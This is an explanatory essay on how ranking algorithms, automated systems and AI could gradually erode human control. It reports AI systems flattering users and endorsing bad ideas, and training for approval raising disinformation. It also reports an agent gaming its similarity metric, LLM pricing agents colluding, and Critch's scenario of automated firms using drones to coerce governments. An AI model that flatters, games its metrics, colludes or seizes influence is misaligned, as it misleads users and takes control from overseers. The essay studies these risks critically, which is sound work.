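Civil society groups in Myanmar say in myanmarinternet.info's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022) that they began warning Facebook in 2012, when rumours on the site were already setting off communal violence. Facebook did not remove the account of the army's commander-in-chief until August 2018, a year after the mass expulsions began.

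During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. They reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that these users spent much less time on the platforms but did not become measurably less polarised. This null result is important, but it does not show that ranking is harmless, because Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the same election and everyone else still used the ranked feed.

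Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts its algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. They found that the algorithm promoted angry posts hostile to the other political side. They also found that people did not prefer the political posts it selected, so engagement was a poor proxy even for what users said they wanted. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to show people more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

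In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported that people who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched the other way did not move back. One reason may be that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties. Together, the experiments make it plausible that ranking can shift attitudes a little within weeks, but they don't show what years of ranking did in a country close to mass violence.

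### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and the government had written the expected savings into its budget. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took the person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. A person might lawfully claim benefits while out of work for half a year, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the other half. The system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculate a debt unless the person could produce old payslips.

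In June 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The cause of the false debts is clear because anyone can redo the arithmetic, but it is hard to say how much a debt contributed to any one death.

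Departmental lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law. The scheme began in 2015 anyway and grew rapidly in 2016, once an online system had replaced most of the human checks. It became a national scandal around the end of that year, and members of an appeals tribunal began rejecting averaged debts in 2017. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to concede a court case, and announced refunds the following May. Until then officials could cite the money recovered as evidence of success, because false debts counted towards the total as much as real ones.

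### Language models trained for approval

Developers can also train a language model to produce whatever an audience likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

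Training generally made the messages more popular, though Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved. It also made most kinds of harmful content more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
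| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell even as its posts became more popular. The 6.3% rise in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that the abstract reports together come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3%, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

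Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That test covered only sales and measured persuasion rather than harm. When El and Zou repeated the training with a simulated audience defined by age, income and similar traits, populism and misrepresentation rose again on average, but election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The experiment therefore shows that training for approval can make a model less honest, but not that greater success always comes with less honesty. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by 39.6% with almost no gain in sales, so competitive success cannot fully explain the increase.

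On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and nobody has measured how many were harmed.

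Models kept flattering users after the withdrawal. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5 in tests designed to provoke them. Two months later, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers higher, which gives developers who train on ratings a reason to keep the flattery. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how often late-2026 models flatter users.

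*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Amazon, where an AI agent had to sort books into groups of similar titles. The agent raised its similarity score by making the groups smaller, until many held a single book and were useless for browsing. Staff noticed, restricted the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. Even then, none of 15 runs met all three of the team's targets.

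### What limited the damage

Sellers who act together can gain at most the monopoly profit from overcharging, because above the monopoly price they lose more from departing customers than they gain from the rest. More capable software does not raise that limit, but it removes the long training period that made collusion by simple programs look impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language models to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they collude, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. In an updated version of the paper, the result also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. When the researchers inserted a passage about avoiding price wars into a model's reasoning, the model charged more.

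Even so, more capable models do not necessarily keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Models that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are also harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others, because a less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting now. Better models could spread overcharging to many more markets, but a catastrophe would need a further step, such as firms using the profits to capture their regulators.

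The Rohingya had no such protection. What happened to them was already a catastrophe, and it stayed within one region partly because posts cannot drive people from their homes without an army or armed mobs. A better ranking algorithm would not create those forces where they were missing. But it might shift opinion more than the small amounts found in the American experiments, and one company can change the feeds of many countries at once, including several close to violence.

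Robodebt ended because outsiders could follow its arithmetic and challenge it in court. A more capable system would probably avoid such a crude mistake, since it could look for the payslips itself. But if it did calculate a false debt, the person billed might have no simple error to show a judge.

OpenAI could undo its April update in about a day because it still had the previous version and few people had come to rely on the new one. Four months later, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. The April update was also easy to catch because its flattery was blatant. A model that had learned which compliments each person would believe might have done just as well in the user trial without the expert testers noticing the flattery.

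## How could people lose control of society when no one sets out to take it?

A company that has handed its purchasing, pricing and hiring to software cannot reverse that decision as easily as OpenAI returned to its earlier model. The company may no longer employ anyone who can do that work, and if it slows down to bring people back, its rivals won't wait. People across a whole society could lose control through this kind of competition, even though each manager and minister has an ordinary reason for each decision.

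### Why the process keeps its course

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explains the term RAAP with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up, and it is agent-agnostic because an observer can predict where the group will end up without knowing who will lead it.

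Critch suspects that correcting or shutting down one AI system or one company would not stop a dangerous economic process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend out of the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave the group.

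A robust process needs something to correct deviations from its course, which Critch calls a control loop. In an economy, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A firm that slows down loses business to firms that don't, so slow methods of production, including human labor, disappear. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent with its own aims, and he doesn't think all such processes are harmful. He endorses a proposal for private bodies to compete at supplying regulation, and he cites research on industries where competition raised safety standards or left them at an intermediate level. Competition can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on what customers and regulators reward.

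### The Production Web

In Critch's main story, technology companies start selling "management assistant" software, which reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and even settle some conflicts between them. Firms that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They trade in materials, property, construction and utilities, and also with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together these firms form a "production web" that needs no supplies from outside. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with generous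 retirement packages.

At first people benefit from this. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes the firms hard to challenge in court, because competition law in the story depends on whether consumers are worse off. The firms find banks too slow and settle their accounts in digital currencies instead, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. Roughly speaking, training has shaped the software to maximise production, and once the firms no longer need to keep people content, less and less of what they make benefits anyone. People eventually agree that something has gone badly wrong, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

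Critch labels this version 1a. Version 1b only swaps the order in which managers and engineers lose their jobs. In version 1c, automated banks keep up with the firms, so regulators can demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries must relax theirs or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them to carry it out. All three versions end the same way despite these differences, so a reform that protected one step, such as keeping people in charge of banks, would not help.

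The three versions illustrate the idea well, but Critch chose their endings, so they are not evidence that a real economy would behave this way. They also share the assumptions that firms with people in charge keep losing to the other firms and that governments never agree to restrain those other firms. If the large economies in version 1c had agreed to keep their strict rules, the firms would have had no lenient country worth moving to. The story also barely covers the firms' shareholders, who have a legal claim on what the firms produce and need water and oxygen like everyone else.

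A faster version, 1d, takes little more than a year. Automated trading organisations run anonymous news sites that shape opinion in their favour, and armed drones visit heads of state to pressure them to comply. This is a story of AI takeover, because the organisations model human institutions and use force to get their way.

### How fast could automated firms win?

The speed of such a process depends mostly on how much faster automated firms grow. Suppose that automated firms hold 5% of a market and grow by 8% a year, while firms that require a person to sign off on decisions hold the other 95% and grow by 3%. After *t* years, the automated firms' sales divided by the other firms' sales will be

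(5 ÷ 95) × (1.08 ÷ 1.03)^*t*

The two groups are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 19 ÷ ln(1.08 ÷ 1.03), or about 62 years. If the automated firms grow by 30% a year instead, this takes about 13 years.

| | Automated firms grow 8% a year | Automated firms grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until they hold half the market | 62 | 13 |
| Years until they hold 95% | 124 | 25 |
| Sales of the human-approved firms when the market is evenly split, compared with the start | 6.3 times | 1.5 times |

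The last row shows why the change could be easy to miss. In the slower case, the firms that keep human sign-off grow to six times their size while their share of the market falls from 95% to 50%. None of them has to fail, and their managers might reasonably think business is going well.

These growth rates are invented, and the model holds them constant for decades. It assumes that regulation and demand do not change, that customers don't care whether a person approved a decision, and that no accident discredits the automated firms. It also assumes that the automated firms grow faster because they skip human sign-off. If people catch expensive mistakes, the firms that keep human sign-off could grow faster instead. A tax that reduced the automated firms' growth to 3% would stop the shares from changing.

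The model leaves out imitation, which could matter more than growth. If, in the slower case, firms with 5% of the remaining human-approved business also dropped the sign-off rule each year, the automated share would reach half in about 10 years instead of 62. Firms may also keep the rule but weaken it, because the people who sign off may come to rely on an AI assistant for their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will probably face competition from such human-AI teams before they face it from autonomous AI.

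### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

A market share is not a society, and people can lose a market while still controlling the government that regulates it. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why the loss would not stop at the market. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these institutions aligned in two ways: explicitly, by acting to steer them, and implicitly, because the institutions need human labour and thought.
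3. If institutions come to need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Institutions depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. A rich industry, for example, can buy influence over the laws that govern it.
6. If the institutions drift far enough, especially together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

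The fourth claim is the problem of proxies again. The second and third are the distinctive part of the argument.

Explicit alignment comes from visible actions such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and donating to causes. Implicit alignment is harder to notice because nobody has ever lived without it. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if voters don't ask for them, and an army that recruits from the population may refuse to fire on it. Explicit alignment often depends on implicit alignment. For example, a strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers.

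#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of that output has gone to pay for labour. People therefore supply most of the work and most of the demand. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas help produce a cup of coffee mainly to earn a living, and the customer can buy it because they also have paid work. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gives others a reason to serve them, unless somebody redistributes income to them.

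Several things besides competition would speed up the replacement of people with AI. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers owe their staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but have almost no comparable obligations to AI systems. People who expect a skill to become obsolete also have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to teach it. This makes the skill scarcer and automation more attractive, possibly before AI can do the job well.

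The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, adds a reason why owners might not intervene. The first firms to delegate to AI do not feel disempowered, because they are winning. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price collapses, because the AI's plan was better. The board still has the legal authority to overrule the AI, but few boards would accept such a loss to use it.

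#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as evolving, with beliefs and practices competing to spread. Some spread by helping the people who adopt them, and others by exploiting human weaknesses. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers would run out of people to spread it, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas without people, that limit disappears, and an ideology could keep spreading even if it killed everyone who believed it.

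One small example comes from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make an unrelated model, Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only that a pattern of behaviour can spread from one AI system to others through published text.

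*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three areas because people can lose influence over it without noticing. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops mattering. But they judge a culture by values that the same culture gave them, so if AI changed those values, they might just feel that they now wanted different things. The argument is plausible but very hard to test, since an ordinary change of taste would feel the same.

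#### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. These needs restrain even dictators, who must worry about coups and uprisings. AI could reduce all these needs at once. Tax revenue would come from automated firms, and software would do the work of officials. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would replace people who might have disobeyed an order, and a state that could predict protests could prevent them.

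Governments would have good reasons to go along with automation. If rival states automated first, they would gain military and economic strength. AI administrators would be cheaper and more consistent than human ones, and if they worked as intended, they would not take bribes or build their own power bases. In the milder outcome, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

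### From less influence to no food

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as before or richer, but they control a shrinking share of what happens. One comparison is with Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience. These cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but they have little influence within the states around them.

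In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI operations bid for the land, energy and raw materials that people need, and suppliers stop making goods for customers who can no longer pay. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might stay cheap.

A shrinking share of income could leave people worse off in absolute terms, even if their income grows. Suppose that the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 5%. Their income is then five times what it was, and they can buy five times as many machine-made goods if the prices of those goods stay constant. But the amount of land is fixed, and if its price also rises a hundredfold, people can afford only a twentieth of the land they could before. If food production still needs as much land, they could go hungry. This would not happen to people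 who already owned farmland and could keep it, or to anyone if food production needed much less land.

Neither kind of loss is automatic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, points out that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. People depend on surgeons and power stations without being subject to them. The analysis counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The second condition is much harder to meet.

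### How loss in one system spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions influence each other in both directions, so one institution may fail to keep another in check, even when a government regulates an industry. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. An industry that profits from replacing people would have similar reasons to lobby, and more money to do it with.

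They also argue that a remedy in one part of society can weaken people's position in another. Suppose a government taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, which protects their influence over the economy. But the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments, so they have lost the leverage they would need if it turned against them. Similarly, a law that protects people from manipulative AI content gives officials more power over what people may read.

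This part of the argument shows that spread is possible, but not that it will happen faster than people can correct it. The tobacco industry also lost many of its battles in the end, and voters who fear for their jobs can use the state against firms as easily as firms can use it against them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher and sociologist Petr Jedlička argues more generally that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest, regulation and revolution, though mostly to explain why these would fail. They don't estimate how strong either side would be, and judging how well people could resist would require separate evidence.

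### Do states that live on oil support the argument?

No country has yet replaced its citizens with AI, so the best real comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Qatar, an extreme case, produced oil and gas worth $45,000 per Qatari in 2006 (Treisman 2010, *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*). Citizens pay no personal income tax and receive free education, free healthcare and a guaranteed government job after high school. Most have been reluctant to campaign for political rights. Their situation resembles relative disempowerment much more than absolute disempowerment.

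Writers on AI often borrow the comparison without checking it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI models, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. But Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. The comparison can test whether citizens lose political influence when the state stops needing their taxes.

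#### Dictatorships with oil

Most of the evidence indicates that oil makes a difference in dictatorships. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes a statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a nontrivial negative effect on democracy. The most reliable effect is that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. In a later version of the review with the same title, Ross (2015) reports that every successful move to democracy since 1960 happened in a country that earned no more from oil and gas than Mexico. He also answers the objection that bad government might cause oil dependence. Companies explore less in badly governed countries, so if oil had no effect on government, we would expect less oil to be found there.

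Oil seems to have made dictatorships less likely to become democratic only after about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had examined data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil harms democracy. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross divided the same data by period and found that from 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over their oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s. On this account, oil does little harm to democracy until the ruler receives the money.

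The effect is still disputed. *Does oil really curse democracy?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, 2018) found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of four measures of democracy in 127 countries from 1974 to 2012. Andersen and Ross attribute the earlier null result to the long historical record it used, but that cannot explain this one, because most of the period studied comes after the takeovers.

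Estimates of how much oil income weakens democracy also vary. Russia's oil and gas income fell by more than three-quarters between 1985 and 1998. Treisman calculated that, based on international patterns, this should have raised its democracy score by 0.5 to 2.4 points on a 21-point scale, a small part of the actual change. But the first dollars of oil income have the largest predicted effect. Equatorial Guinea went from no oil income in 1990 to $13,674 per person in 2005, and the same method predicts that its score would fall by almost six points. A state that began to rely on AI profits would also be starting from nearly nothing, so the effect might be closer to the one predicted for Equatorial Guinea than to the one for Russia.

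#### Democracies with oil

Several large oil producers remained democratic. Treisman lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as stable liberal democracies, and Trinidad and Tobago also scored as a consolidated democracy in the data he used. In Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without. Ross finds the research on democracies divided. Some studies conclude that oil makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and a third group finds that it can help bring down democracies in poorer countries. The question is hard to settle because few democracies outside the rich world are oil-rich.

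Guyana is a recent test of the theory because its democracy was fragile when it found a lot of oil. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that the discovery has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts. But production began only in 2019, so a slow effect might not have appeared yet.

If AI revenue worked like oil revenue, an established democracy would have a good chance of surviving it, and dictatorships would become harder to remove. That would be a serious harm, but a much smaller one than people everywhere losing their influence.

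#### Is taxation the reason?

The comparison holds only if the correlation exists because rulers can do without their citizens. Ross describes a relevant field experiment by Laura Paler in the Blora district of Indonesia. People monitored their officials more when she led them to think of public money as taxes they had paid, but not when she led them to think of it as a windfall. Surveys in 15 African countries show a similar pattern. As resource income rose, people thought the government enforced taxes less, and they demanded less democracy.

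But the international statistics on taxation are fragile, and other explanations fit too. Oil money can pay for repression, and it can make office more valuable, so that rulers fight harder to keep it. Both explanations would also apply to AI profits, even if the state needed its citizens as much as before.

#### How far the comparison carries

The comparison with oil could understate or overstate the danger from AI. AI could be worse in one respect, because oil revenue frees a government only from its dependence on taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and run the ministries, so its success does not show what would happen if the state could do without them altogether.

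On the other hand, AI profits would probably go first to private companies. Treisman notes that when private owners hold a country's oil, the government has to bargain with them, which could make politics more open and competitive. But with AI, the government would be bargaining with company owners, who might have no interest in protecting anyone else's vote.

A more basic limit of the comparison is that people rule the oil states. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary citizens can lose influence to a king, a party or an army when the state no longer needs their money, but it doesn't show whether rulers could lose their own influence to machines.

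### The steps that rest on argument alone

Support for the six claims varies widely. There are historical examples of the first two. Oil states lend some support to the third, at least for taxation and mainly in dictatorships. Robodebt and the pricing algorithms are examples of the fourth. The tobacco industry illustrates the fifth, but one industry's influence is much narrower than a gradual loss of control across society. The sixth claim, that all people would lose control and be unable to recover it, has no historical precedent and rests on argument alone, as does the ending of the Production Web.

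That argument is weakest on ownership. Tom Davidson, who writes about how AI could concentrate power, explained the problem in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he called very rough notes. If people stop earning wages, the income goes to whoever owns the firms, machines and land, and by default those owners are people. Competition explains why an owner would let AI make every decision, but not why the AI would end up owning anything. A person could tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it and still own the proceeds. If AI systems did somehow earn wages, governments could tax them.

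Ownership does not guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs because new wealth grew faster than old. Owners who cannot follow what their firms are doing may also have little real control over them. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people, and most of them did not starve, so the example does not show that machines would acquire the influence that owners lose.

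The same difficulty applies to political leaders. Davidson asks how exactly the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would lose power. They are few enough to negotiate, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have strong reason to stop a race that was about to make them irrelevant. If they could trust their AI systems, those systems would warn them. He concludes that gradual disempowerment is more likely to leave power with a small elite than to take it from everyone. He guesses that the disempowerment of all people despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is his own judgement after a couple of days with the paper, and he offers no model to support the estimate.

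Davidson also tried to make the strongest opposing case, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. In his scenario, the AI systems don't seek power, but they serve people imperfectly, and firms gain an advantage by tolerating this. People come to believe whatever justifies the way they make money, such as that it's fine for an AI system to spend resources on its own projects, or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. Those who disagree use AI less, found fewer companies and slowly lose ground. People's share of ownership shrinks gradually, through many choices that they defend at the time.

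The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time. Davidson doubts that it would, because people could use millions of AI systems to fix the misalignment. A central question in the dispute is therefore whether AI that did exactly what its users wanted would keep people from losing control. Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough.

If an elite kept control, that would still be a catastrophe for most people, and perhaps an existential one if nobody could ever remove the elite. The case for this outcome needs far fewer unsupported steps than the case for everyone losing control. It requires AI to replace workers, officials and soldiers, and the owners and rulers to behave roughly as the rulers of oil states have. But it gives no reason why the owners and rulers would lose control too.

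## Is human influence already shrinking?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which human influence shrinks, but they don't give it a probability or a date. If this had already begun, workers' share of income would be falling and AI would be making decisions that people used to make. People would also be losing the skills they need to take the work back, and some would regret having deferred to AI.

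Each of these changes can also be harmless. A sailor who buys a GPS receiver may forget how to steer by the stars, but *Who's in Charge?* does not count this as disempowerment, because the sailor still sees the situation correctly and goes where they want. Delegation is ordinary as long as people can check the result and take the task back. It threatens collective control if it weakens people's hold over employers, governments or public opinion in a way they would struggle to reverse. The evidence so far mostly concerns individuals over weeks or months.

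### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* studies "situational disempowerment". A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The definition does not depend on how much power the person has, so a prisoner who understands their position and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered.

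In one example, a resident wants to protect a forest from developers but is short of time, so they ask an AI system to write a public comment, and it misstates their view. This is situational disempowerment, but the resident can still send another comment. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and structural, because it narrows the range of actions open to people. If it happened in the forest example, officials would no longer need to care what residents thought, however well the residents expressed it.

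The two kinds of disempowerment can occur separately. Someone who loses their job to software may understand exactly what happened and still act on their own values. A study of situational disempowerment would not detect that loss.

The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" counts as agreeing with a human's "moderate".

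Transcripts rarely show what a person really values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

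The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, for example by acting on it. In another 0.018%, or about 270, they seemed to have done something that went against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

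The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. The rate was less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing too readily and much less often by inventing facts. In the most common pattern, the user looked for confirmation and built on it.

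The researchers examined the trend in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The cause is uncertain. Different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, much as people preferred the flattering answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

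This is good evidence that some people defer to AI in ways they regret, and that even a rare problem affects many people when use is so widespread. It is weak evidence about collective control, because somebody who lets Claude write their love letters can still vote, strike and change jobs. The results would matter more for society if people handed over their public choices in the same way, but the "society and culture" category is too broad to show how often they do. The study also covers only consumer conversations with one company's chatbot, not decisions inside firms and governments.

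The researchers expect human-AI teams to compete with workers, and suggest that these teams could turn the individual problem into a collective one. If the teams' output systematically departs from their human members' values, important work would drift away from human values even though people still took part in all of it. There is no data yet on whether this is happening.

### Can AI change opinions without people noticing?

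People could also lose collective influence if AI shaped the opinions that guide how they vote and act. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence about how easily AI could do this.

Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower method on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

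The results are compatible if AI persuades well when a conversation is about persuasion and poorly when it inserts arguments into conversations about other things. The covert experiment is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo worried that AI could change people's values without their noticing, and the experiment was a direct attempt to change opinions that way, which barely worked. But an eight-week experiment on one policy cannot rule out a slower change over many years, particularly if a person's friends, teachers and newspapers all rely on similar AI systems.

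The large effect of open persuasion raises a different concern, because it gives an advantage to any campaign, company or government that can afford to hold millions of such conversations. Those organisations would still choose what the AI argues for, so influence would pass from the public to whoever runs the AI, not to the AI itself.

### Could people take the work back?

A society that wants to stop relying on AI needs people who can still do the work. The best evidence on whether people keep their skills while using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors who find more of these growths prevent more cancers and deaths, so a loss of skill would matter to patients.

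Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started to use AI for some of their colonoscopies. They compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, summarises the results.

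The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind. It also noted that patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and a seasonal pattern or an unrelated trend could also have caused some of the drop.

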